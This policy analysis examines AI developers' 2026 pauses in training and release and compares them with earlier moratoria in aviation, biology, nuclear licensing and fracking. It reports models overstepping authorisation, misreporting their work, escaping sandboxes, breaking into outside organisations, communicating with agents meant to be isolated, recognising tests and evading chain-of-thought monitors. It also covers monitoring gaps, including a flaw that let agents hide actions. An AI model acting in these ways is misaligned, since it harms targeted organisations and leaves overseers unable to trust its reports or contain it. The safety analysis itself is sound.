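For containment, at least, regulators could borrow a standard from cybersecurity. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that a mainstream cybersecurity company that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and possibly regulatory action. Such companies routinely test dangerous tools in isolated environments and are expected to make the isolation work. No older industry has a comparable standard for showing that a model is not scheming.

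When several developers have similar failures, each can also point to the others in its own defense. Meta described its case as similar to "previously reported instances with other companies". Anthropic listed ways its incidents were less serious than OpenAI's. Both statements may be accurate, but neither shows that the risk is acceptable. Such comparisons could even lower expectations, since each new disclosure makes the next one look more normal.

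Halting a single developer also achieves less if its customers switch to other developers. Suppose three developers have equal market shares and the risk of misuse is proportional to use. Halting one removes a third of the risk if its customers stop using AI altogether, but only a ninth if two-thirds of them switch.

That calculation applies to harm done by users, not to harm done by a company's own models during training or testing. If OpenAI had halted its tests in early July, the Hugging Face break-in would not have happened, whatever its competitors were doing. The claim that stopping one company is pointless is therefore much weaker for internal deployment than for release.

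### Why a joint halt costs less

When developers' safety arguments share a weakness, each developer loses less of its lead if they all stop together than if it stops alone. If a company 12 weeks ahead of its nearest rival halts for six weeks, its lead falls to about six weeks if the rival carries on, but stays at 12 if the rival halts for the same period. Six weeks is the minimum delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November for training its latest model, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

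This is true of any joint halt, but a shared problem helps in two further ways. Every company has to do the repair work anyway, so each would lose part of the time even without a joint halt. One repair may also serve them all. Irregular removed the fault for all four customers when it corrected its tests, and a better way to monitor models would also spread if its inventor published it.

A joint halt still has drawbacks. Computers stand idle, revenue arrives later, and any developer outside the agreement gains on those inside it. The companies also have to agree that they have the same problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a slowdown in September, and The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed him. Mark Zuckerberg argued for continued rapid development, although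 Meta's model had been affected by the same faulty tests as Anthropic's. A company that blames such an incident on its supplier can conclude that changing the tests is enough.

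## Pausing training or release until better evidence exists

By early December 2026 the leading developers had not agreed to halt together. OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused parts of their work, for periods ranging from 11 days to at least six weeks, while continuing the rest. How much such a pause improves safety depends on which part of the work stops.

### What a pause can stop

A frontier model passes through four stages, and a developer can pause any of them.

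The first is pretraining, in which a model learns patterns from huge amounts of data. If a developer does not pretrain a model, nobody can steal it, misuse it or lose control of it. Existing models remain as dangerous as before, though, and the developer can still make them more capable with further training.

That further training is mostly reinforcement learning, during which the model often runs code or uses other tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) counts these runs among the company's highest-risk work because they combine advanced abilities with access to tools and networks. Pausing them keeps a model from learning to cheat for rewards and from breaking out of its training environment. But a pause in reinforcement learning alone doesn't address the risks of testing, so it would not have prevented OpenAI's models from breaking into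 Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

Internal deployment gives the model much more freedom. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI's staff can connect a model at this stage to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. Pausing internal deployment prevents the model from leaking data, sabotaging research or helping to build its successor. But the model can still misbehave in training, and a thief can still copy its weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

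Holding back a public release protects people from customers who would misuse the model and from the mistakes it would make if millions of people relied on it, but it doesn't change the risks inside the company. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), Anthropic told Axios in November that keeping a model in-house does not eliminate the risks.

The kind of pause a developer needs therefore depends on which safety argument it lacks. If it cannot show that its defences against criminal users work, it can hold back the release. This achieves much less when the developer cannot show that the model is not scheming, because the model is already running inside the company's own systems.

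### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, because of the break-in and the warning about Astra in its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI announced the halt on 18 August, after it had ended, so outsiders could not judge beforehand what should end it.

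During those weeks OpenAI rebuilt parts of its research systems. It isolated risky work from the internet more strictly and removed shared services that an attacker could exploit. For models at least as capable as its Sol series, it also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools. Detectors now examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models need to run.

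The new monitoring is an improvement, but it is slow. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work. A model could therefore keep going for an hour. By November OpenAI had a "control room" that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家, but someone still has to give the order.

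OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning stayed on hold for longer. On 18 August the company still wanted to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before restarting the run, which it did on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes the restart to new safety and security requirements that were in place by then. But OpenAI had also promised more evidence of alignment, and it is much harder to establish that ten more days produced enough of it than that a security requirement is in place.

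The hold did not delay a product either, because it applied to runs for future versions of Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra itself on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had reported on 10 August, while parts of the work on Astra were still on hold, that OpenAI would eventually release it, so the company had announced the outcome before it had the evidence.

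In OpenAI's defence, its framework already required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have ignored that rule.

### Anthropic's halted tests

Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August, a month after disclosing that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. It had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks for rewards. It continued to release new models. Exame reports that in November the company described stricter evaluation rules, including a temporary suspension of some tests that gave models internet access.

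Pausing the cyber evaluations removed the hazard at once, since the break-ins had happened during those tests. But developers rely on these evaluations to find out how dangerous a model is, so a long pause would leave Anthropic with less evidence for its next safety argument. The sensible remedy is to make the tests safe and restart them.

### How OpenAI's September pause ended

On 20 September a research model that OpenAI was training found a configuration error and used it to get limited access to the internet, where it queried a public chatbot. OpenAI halted the training, testing and internal use of its most capable models.

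The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to OpenAI's statement of 23 October, which The Tribune quotes at length in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had therefore been training again for three weeks before it announced the restart.

OpenAI justified the restart with an experiment in which it told teams of AI agents to try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found errors in OpenAI's own services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. They used these to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate them from. OpenAI reported the software flaws to the maintainers, tightened its network restrictions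 and barred the training environments from the internet.

After all this, OpenAI claimed only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. There could still be a route that is hard to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. The claim is probably accurate, but it concerns containment and does little to explain why the model looked for a way out.

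Outsiders had not checked the repairs when OpenAI announced the restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research published a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems, done earlier in the year. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The review predates the September repairs, so it does not count against those repairs, but it shows why a company's assurance that it has fixed its systems is weaker evidence than an outsider's inspection.

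### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in reporting its work to users. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done. It also reported that the model pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

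Jain explained that OpenAI has to balance caution against persistence, because a model that is careful to stay within its instructions may also give up at the first obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models, which made it useful but may also have made it overstep its instructions.

OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was separate from its training pause, which the company said did not affect that model. Altman described the cancellation as normal business, saying the company did not ship the model because it would not have been good for users. In November, however, OpenAI cited the same decision as an example of its safety requirements delaying a release. Both descriptions can be true, but dropping a disappointing product does not necessarily show that a company would hold back a profitable one.

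OpenAI hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same underlying model. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. In OpenAI's tests, which thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* covers in detail, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which resembles one of the faults that had led OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1. The fault may be much milder in GPT-6.2, and OpenAI evidently found it acceptable.

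The same results make the tests less reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. By the end of the seven weeks, OpenAI had a model it was willing to sell, but its means of judging that model had become less reliable.

### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

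Anthropic announced three restrictions on 30 November in an essay by Dario Amodei. None resulted from a failed test, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the main one, a delay to pretraining.

Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the next generation needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". In effect, Anthropic acknowledged a gap in its safety argument before the model existed, when stopping is cheapest and there are no weights to steal.

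Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Scripps News. Customers can still use its existing models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Under the third restriction, after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its staff will wait 14 days before using it for research into making AI more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and may lengthen it. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

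A two-week waiting period leaves little time to notice a problem. Anthropic did not discover an April break-in by one of its models until July. The wait will help only if someone uses it to examine the model closely.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is using the extra time to work on safety and security. Dozens of employees had already moved to these projects, and more than 100 others are now joining them, mainly from the teams that make models more capable. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make their weights harder to steal. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and is replacing some outside software with its own.

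The table puts the year's pauses side by side.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's cyber abilities | Runs on the latest models intended for release | Smaller runs and tests | Two weeks, by 18 August | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest run | The same | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Smaller runs; preparing Astra for release | Until 28 August | Checked safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
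| Anthropic, tests and training | Followed Claude's break-ins during tests | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Releases of new models | Several weeks for the training environments | Safer tests, with stricter rules |
| OpenAI, most capable models | Research model reached the internet | Training, testing and internal use | Agents' attacks on OpenAI's own containment | 11 days, to 1 October | Repairs to the flaws that the agents found |
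| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and overstepping in internal tests | Public release | Plans for more training of the same base model | Permanent; GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November | None, since OpenAI dropped the model |
| Anthropic, pretraining | A higher standard, with no incident | Pretraining of the next model | Sale of existing models | At least six weeks, to January | Better security for weights and better alignment |
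| Anthropic, release | Safety work lagging behind development | General release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models | Open | Safety and security measures that keep pace |
| Anthropic, waiting period | Worry about recursive self-improvement | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | Safety, security and alignment work | 14 days per model | The date alone |

### What the pauses produced

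OpenAI's pauses mostly produced safeguards. The company strengthened isolation and widened monitoring in August, then repaired specific holes in the autumn. The September pause also produced new evidence, because the agents' escapes showed engineers where the containment was weak. That evidence counted against the old containment, and it supports confidence in the new containment only to the extent that the repairs worked.

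All of this supports a control argument. A trustworthiness argument needs evidence that the models would not try to do harm, which is much harder to find. OpenAI reported that it was applying its alignment techniques at more stages of training, which may have made its models behave better. But its next release did no better than GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Engineers can find and close a hole in a network within days and know that they have closed it. Nobody can yet establish as firmly that a capable model is not scheming. A pause of 11 days or six weeks can therefore give a developer time to complete a control argument that was nearly ready. It cannot help much with an argument that depends on undiscovered methods, and a developer that needs such an argument might have to stop for years or find a different response.

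OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model had got worse, which is some evidence that its release standard affects its decisions. Anthropic's six weeks have so far led to staff transfers and security repairs. Its next model does not exist yet, so it is too early to tell whether the time will improve alignment.

### The case against pausing

The most common objection to pausing is that rivals would continue. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A company that pauses alone can lose much of its lead, and the world may be no safer, because a less careful rival would reach the same capability just as soon and have more influence over what happens next.

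This objection is strong against long pauses by a single company and weaker against the pauses of 2026. Those were short, and most of them dealt with risks from the company's own models in its own systems, which a company can reduce whatever its rivals do. A company can also make its pause depend on its rivals' behaviour. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, thezvi proposed that Anthropic, which then had a lead, should hold back its next top models until the end of the year unless OpenAI released an upgrade or somebody caught up. Because of legal concerns, he did not want Anthropic to announce this. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, which would have ended the hold about six weeks early. Anthropic would have lost little, but the example also shows how easily one company's release can end another's restraint.

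A subtler objection is that progress jumps when a pause ends. Developers keep buying chips and developing ideas during the pause, so they can then train a much larger model than their last one. Researchers call this buildup a compute overhang. Progress soon returns to the old trend, so the pause delays it less than it seemed to.

Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power a developer can put into a training run doubles every six months. If it trains a new model every three months, each run uses about 1.4 times as much as the last. If it pauses for a year, its next run uses four times as much as the one before the pause. If better methods also double what each chip achieves over that year, effective computing power rises eightfold. Safety evidence about the old model would be of little use in judging the new one, and nobody would have learned from the three models the developer would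 otherwise have trained in between.

The strength of the overhang objection depends on the length of the pause. At the same rate of growth, a developer would have about 17% more computing power after a six-week pause than at the start, and about 4% more after an 11-day pause. Neither increase is dangerous, so the overhang is a reason to worry about pauses of a year or more, but not a reason to avoid short ones like those of 2026. The longer pauses are also the ones that might allow enough time to produce a trustworthiness argument.

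The phrase "accumulated computing power" is also a little misleading, because nobody can store an idle chip's time. The developer accumulates chips during a pause, but it would have owned those anyway. After a year-long pause, it can train roughly the model it would have been training without the pause. It could train a larger one only by devoting a bigger share of its chips to the run, which a company in a hurry to catch up might well do. A pause on releases could also slow chip purchases, because it cuts revenue.

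A fairly simple remedy is for a developer to agree to resume in steps, starting with a model only slightly larger than its last one and testing it before going further. This restores the intermediate models but slows the return. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it ran smaller experiments before restarting its largest run. A company that does this alone will fall behind its rivals, which will have trained larger models in the meantime.

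Opponents also point out that smaller-scale research continues during a pause. In August, OpenAI stopped its largest run but not its smaller ones, and many ideas for better models come from small experiments. Stopping those too would be self-defeating, because the developer needs them to study its models' behaviour. Safety research is also hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. For example, a training method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks makes it safer and probably more useful.

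Anthropic's transfer of staff could partly limit the buildup of ideas for improving capabilities, if the people who normally do that work spend the six weeks on security and alignment. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley argued that these transfers make the announcement more than a delay. Rivals can also see that Anthropic is giving up capabilities work, though it could reverse the transfers quickly.

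### Commercial pressure and resumption conditions

The last objection is that a pause without a clear resumption condition (the evidence or event that would end it) will end when it becomes too expensive. Anthropic is a case to watch. It began trading publicly on 19 November, reached a valuation of $2 trillion that day and had fallen to around $1.3 trillion by the time of the announcement. Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

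Yet Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is weak evidence that investors do not always punish caution, because Anthropic had already told Axios about a delay in pretraining the week before, and many other things affect a share price on a single day. Investors may also tolerate a delay of six weeks but lose patience after six months.

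A resumption condition resists this pressure best if the developer states it in advance and could fail to meet it, and if someone without a financial interest checks the result. No pause in 2026 met all three criteria. OpenAI's framework set a condition for Astra in advance, but the company judged the result itself. The September pause came closest to a real test, because whether agents escape has a clear answer. But OpenAI ran the test, chose the repairs and announced the restart afterwards.

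OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September would improve on this by making a one-off condition permanent, since every frontier reinforcement learning run would need its safety documentation before it could continue. thezvi would extend the senior leaders' veto to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold it alone.

Anthropic's January date leaves it unclear whether the company will end the delay because the date has arrived or because it has met its standard. "At least six weeks" suggests that the standard takes priority, but Anthropic will judge for itself whether it has met it, and earlier in the year it withdrew a pledge to stop when its safeguards fell short. If the company postpones again in January because its security or alignment work is unfinished, that will be good evidence that it is holding itself to the standard. If it starts on time, outsiders will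 need to see what changed between November and January to tell whether the delay made the model safer.

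## What past moratoria on uncertain technologies achieved

The pauses that AI developers announced in 2026 mostly lasted days or weeks. In other fields, scientists, funders and regulators have stopped work for months or years because nobody could show that it was safe. Five of these cases are well documented. Only the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted until the missing evidence was available. In the other four, the people in charge agreed on safeguards, answered an easier question or decided to accept more risk.

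### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, the MAX's new flight-control software, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

China and the European Union grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within two days of its second crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, at first refused to do so because it saw no common fault in the data. In effect, the FAA wanted proof of danger before it would ground the aircraft, whereas the foreign regulators would not let it fly without proof that it was safe. On 13 March 2019, new data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths, and the FAA grounded the aircraft by emergency order, according to its *Continued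 Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020).

Regulators then needed to know whether MCAS could misfire again and whether pilots could cope if it did. Boeing rewrote the software so that it compares two sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly. Steve Dickson, the FAA's chief, piloted the aircraft for two hours in September 2020, though the FAA (2020) cautioned that it still had key steps of its evaluation to complete.

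The FAA ended its grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020), it ordered the repairs and set the minimum pilot training on the same day. Under the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), each existing American MAX had to stay grounded until its operator had made the repairs, trained its pilots and done the required maintenance.

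The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, and the company stopped building the plane for several months. Boeing had predicted a return to service by the end of 2019, but it had no power to end the grounding, and the FAA refused to work to Boeing's schedule.

Victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader distrusted the review because of the FAA's ties to Boeing (Flying, 2020). They had a point, since Dickson himself conceded flaws in the original certification (FlightGlobal, 2020). But the Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing 737 Max cleared by FAA to take to the skies again* (2020) reports that the FAA cooperated with regulators worldwide, and that several of them did their own checks before letting the MAX fly.

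The MCAS repair appears to have worked. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because of an unrelated manufacturing fault. Twenty months of scrutiny had resolved regulators' question about the aircraft but provided little assurance about manufacturing.

### Recombinant DNA

By 1974 biologists could join DNA from different species and copy the result inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. They usually used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Nobody knew whether an altered strain might escape and spread.

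Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to stop giving bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that the halt would delay worthwhile experiments, perhaps permanently.

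Berg's committee could not enforce any of this. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The field was small, which probably helped. Researchers needed plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry foreign genes into bacteria, and requested them from the few laboratories that had them. Time's *Doomsday* reports that Berg was shocked to learn that some requests came from scientists planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up two years earlier.

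The committee wanted the halt to last until scientists had either better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to prevent the spread of the new molecules. Containing the molecules was much easier than evaluating the hazards. The committee also called for an international meeting early the following year, so the halt had an approximate end date from the start.

About 150 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported agreement that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead, under containment that matched the estimated risk. It described four levels of containment. For minimal risk, researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. For high risk, they would work behind air locks, shower on leaving and filter or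 incinerate the exhaust air. Some experiments stayed on hold, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

Evidence about the hazards was still missing. Berg and colleagues wrote that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survived in the outside world, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying DNA from higher organisms could infect animals. They called their risk levels interim. Some of the containment was not yet available, because for some experiments it relied on bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, which researchers were still developing.

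In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on the Asilomar conference. A few years later, government scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, exposed mice to the bacteria and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. From 1979 NIH loosened its rules in stages. The researchers had resumed work without knowing the risk, but they followed strict rules and collected evidence as they worked, which is how research should resume when there is no proof of safety.

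The NIH guidelines bound only scientists whose institutions took NIH money, and some work moved elsewhere. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard went to Porton Down, a British military site, to try to clone the human insulin gene, because the American rules required a high-containment laboratory that the team could not get at home. Genentech, a private company, produced human insulin first, using a chemically synthesized gene that avoided the strictest rules.

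### Praise and criticism of Asilomar

The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* calls the meeting a watershed in the regulation of the technology but notes that its broader implications remain controversial.

Admirers see the moratorium as responsible self-restraint of a kind few industries have shown. The scientists who had the most to gain from the experiments stopped them before any accident, persuaded their competitors to stop too, and then accepted rules that were strict at first and would loosen only as knowledge improved.

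Critics object first that insiders ran the process. When scientists asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, it set up a committee under Berg, a pioneer of the technique, who then chaired the organising committee for Asilomar. Lawyers attended the conference, but most of the people who wrote the rules would have to follow them and wanted to get back to work.

The critics also object that the agenda was narrow. The summary statement is almost entirely about laboratory accidents. It gives large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture only a sentence or two, and omits biological weapons and the question of whether people should alter human genes. Once the organisers had defined the problem as laboratory safety, molecular biologists looked like the natural people to solve it.

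The documents support both objections. The missing evidence was outside molecular biologists' expertise. Berg and colleagues conceded that molecular biologists did not generally study how bacteria survive in nature, and that they would need help from specialists in infection and ecology. Defenders can reply that the hazards turned out to be smaller than many had feared, although nobody at Asilomar knew that at the time.

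The narrow agenda also helped the conference to succeed. Around 150 people could agree in a few days on safety precautions such as air locks and lab coats, but they would probably not have agreed on the ethics of altering human genes. The claim that only insiders could have handled the question is the weaker part of the defence. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk experiments planned at Harvard and MIT. A panel of local citizens studied the subject for several months and reached much the same answer as the scientists, recommending that the work proceed with some extra precautions. This delayed the universities' work by about half a year.

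### Influenza and gain-of-function research

Influenza researchers tried a voluntary halt in 2012. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. Critics feared that the altered virus would leak or that somebody would copy it.

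In January 2012, 39 researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in research that could make H5N1 bird flu more transmissible in mammals, to allow time for public discussion. They ended it in January 2013, saying that governments and health authorities had had time to review their safety rules, and asked colleagues with American funding to wait for new US rules. The pause gave people time to discuss the research but did not establish how likely a laboratory accident was to start a pandemic.

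In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. That October the US government paused new funding for some gain-of-function studies, which give a virus new abilities. The pause covered studies that researchers could expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and would last until the government adopted a new policy. Scientists with other funding could continue, though officials asked them to stop voluntarily.

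The government commissioned a large study of risks and benefits. Records of laboratory accidents were too poor for reliable absolute figures, so the consultants mostly estimated how much more dangerous an altered virus would be than a natural one. In December 2017 the health department introduced an extra review for such proposals, and on the same day NIH lifted the pause, which had lasted more than three years. Reviewers later approved work by Fouchier and Kawaoka, whose experiments had started the controversy.

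The condition for lifting the earlier suspension required only a new policy, so the government could meet it without settling the scientific question. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote another policy.

### Nuclear licences and spent fuel

Nuclear reactors produce spent fuel that stays radioactive for thousands of years, and the United States has no permanent disposal site for it. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, said it would not continue licensing them unless it had reasonable confidence that someone could and would dispose of the fuel safely.

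The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2015) describes how that confidence changed. In 1984 the agency expected an underground repository to open between 2007 and 2009. In 1990 it expected one in the first quarter of the twenty-first century. In 2010 it dropped the date and wrote that a repository would be available "when necessary". By then it also considered fuel safe at a plant for 60 years after the plant's licence expired, up from 30.

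In June 2012, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2010 findings in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The court reasoned that "reasonable assurance" of a repository did not make the chance of failure remote enough to ignore. The NRC therefore had to examine what would happen if no repository ever opened. It also had to improve its analysis of leaks and fires in the pools where spent fuel cools.

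On 7 August 2012 the NRC stopped issuing final licences that depended on the rejected findings, but it continued to review applications. The halt disrupted the industry little. World Nuclear News' *NRC suspends final licensing decisions* explained that a plant whose licence was about to expire could keep operating if it had applied for renewal in time. Those reactors continued to produce spent fuel during the halt.

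The commissioners gave their staff until 5 September 2014 to finish a new rule, according to an NRC staff paper. They approved it on 26 August, after 13 public meetings and more than 33,000 comments. Their supporting study concluded that fuel could stay above ground indefinitely if no repository ever opened. It assumed that plants would replace the steel and concrete casks every 100 years and that some institution would always exist to look after them.

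In *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), a different panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule. The judges accepted a qualitative discussion of the chance that no repository would open. They also accepted the assumption of permanent supervision, although the NRC had acknowledged that the consequences would be "catastrophic" if supervision failed. The country still had no prospective repository site.

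The NRC supplied what the court had asked for, and its work on leaks and fires was new. But the court had asked for an account of what would happen without a repository, which is easier to provide than an actual repository. Environmental groups objected that the new rule no longer rested on a finding that safe disposal was feasible. The agency replied that the law had never required such a finding, and reaffirmed its view that disposal was technically feasible. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, carried a statement calling the agency "industry-dominated", though it also observed that the moratorium had hardly held up any new reactors.

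### Fracking in England

Fracking, which pumps fluid into rock at high pressure to release gas, can set off small earthquakes. In 2011, tremors near Blackpool stopped work at Cuadrilla's shale well, the first in England to be fracked. Ministers let fracking resume in December 2012 under a "traffic light" rule that required companies to stop pumping after any tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more.

Cuadrilla fracked again at another Lancashire site in 2018 and 2019. In August 2019 it set off a magnitude 2.9 tremor that people felt across the area. Pumping had already stopped, so a rule requiring the company to stop could not have prevented it. That November the government declared a moratorium, because the industry's regulator had concluded that nobody could reliably predict the likelihood or size of such tremors. Ministers would reconsider only if there was compelling new evidence.

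In 2022 gas prices soared after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the government asked the British Geological Survey whether the science had advanced. The Survey found that forecasting these tremors was still difficult and that there were few new data. Liz Truss's government lifted the moratorium anyway that September. Jacob Rees-Mogg, the business secretary, argued that the country should tolerate more risk and disturbance to secure its energy supply. Rishi Sunak replaced Truss the following month and restored the moratorium about five weeks after she had lifted it, before any company had fracked a well.

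Rees-Mogg acknowledged that he was changing the standard. He also argued that scientists could not improve their forecasts without more wells to study. Companies had fracked only three shale wells in England, and the moratorium prevented a fourth. Data from foreign wells are of limited use because tremors depend heavily on local geology. A moratorium can therefore prevent people from collecting the evidence needed to lift it.

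### The five cases compared

The virology case takes two rows in the table because the researchers and the government stopped different things.

| Halt | Who could stop the work | Missing evidence | What ended it | Length | Did the evidence arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | The researchers, voluntarily | Whether altered bacteria could spread and cause disease | Agreement on containment at Asilomar | Seven months; US guidelines came 16 months later | Mostly after work had resumed |
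| H5N1 transmission, 2012–13 | The researchers, voluntarily | Chance of a pandemic from an accident or misuse | Researchers judged that the debate had had enough time | One year | No |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | The US government, as funder | The same, for influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | A new review policy | Three years and two months | Partly, as relative estimates |
| Nuclear licences, 2012–14 | The NRC, after a court ruling | Effects of having no repository; pool leaks and fires | A new rule and supporting study | Just over two years | Yes for the court's questions, but still no repository |
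| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20 | Aviation regulators | Whether the aircraft was safe with MCAS | Repairs, tests and new pilot training | 20 months in the US | Yes |
| English fracking, 2019–22 and since October 2022 | Ministers | How to predict tremors | A change of prime minister, then another | Nearly three years, then restored | No |

### Why some halts held

The two voluntary halts held because few laboratories could do the work and their leaders knew one another. A researcher who broke a halt would have found it hard to hide the violation, since the point of the experiments was to publish the results. A company that sells a product, or uses one privately, has no such reason to reveal what it has done.

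The FAA, the NRC and British ministers did not need anyone's cooperation in this way, because each controlled a permission that nobody could proceed without. A funder has less power, because it can restrict only the work it pays for. Even a strong regulator controls only its own territory, and restricting one source of a risk can increase another. Britain went on importing gas, some of it from American shale, so part of the burden fell on people who lived near wells in the United States.

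All five halts came with a condition for resuming, but the conditions were of different kinds. The NRC and the US government could meet theirs by writing a rule or a policy, and both did. English ministers made theirs depend on a scientific advance that nobody knew how to achieve, and Truss's government dropped the condition when gas became expensive. The FAA's condition is the best model of the five. Boeing could have failed to meet it, but engineers knew what they had to change and how to test it. Such a condition is possible only when someone understands the cause of the danger. The FAA could learn from two crashes, but Berg's committee had no accident to study.

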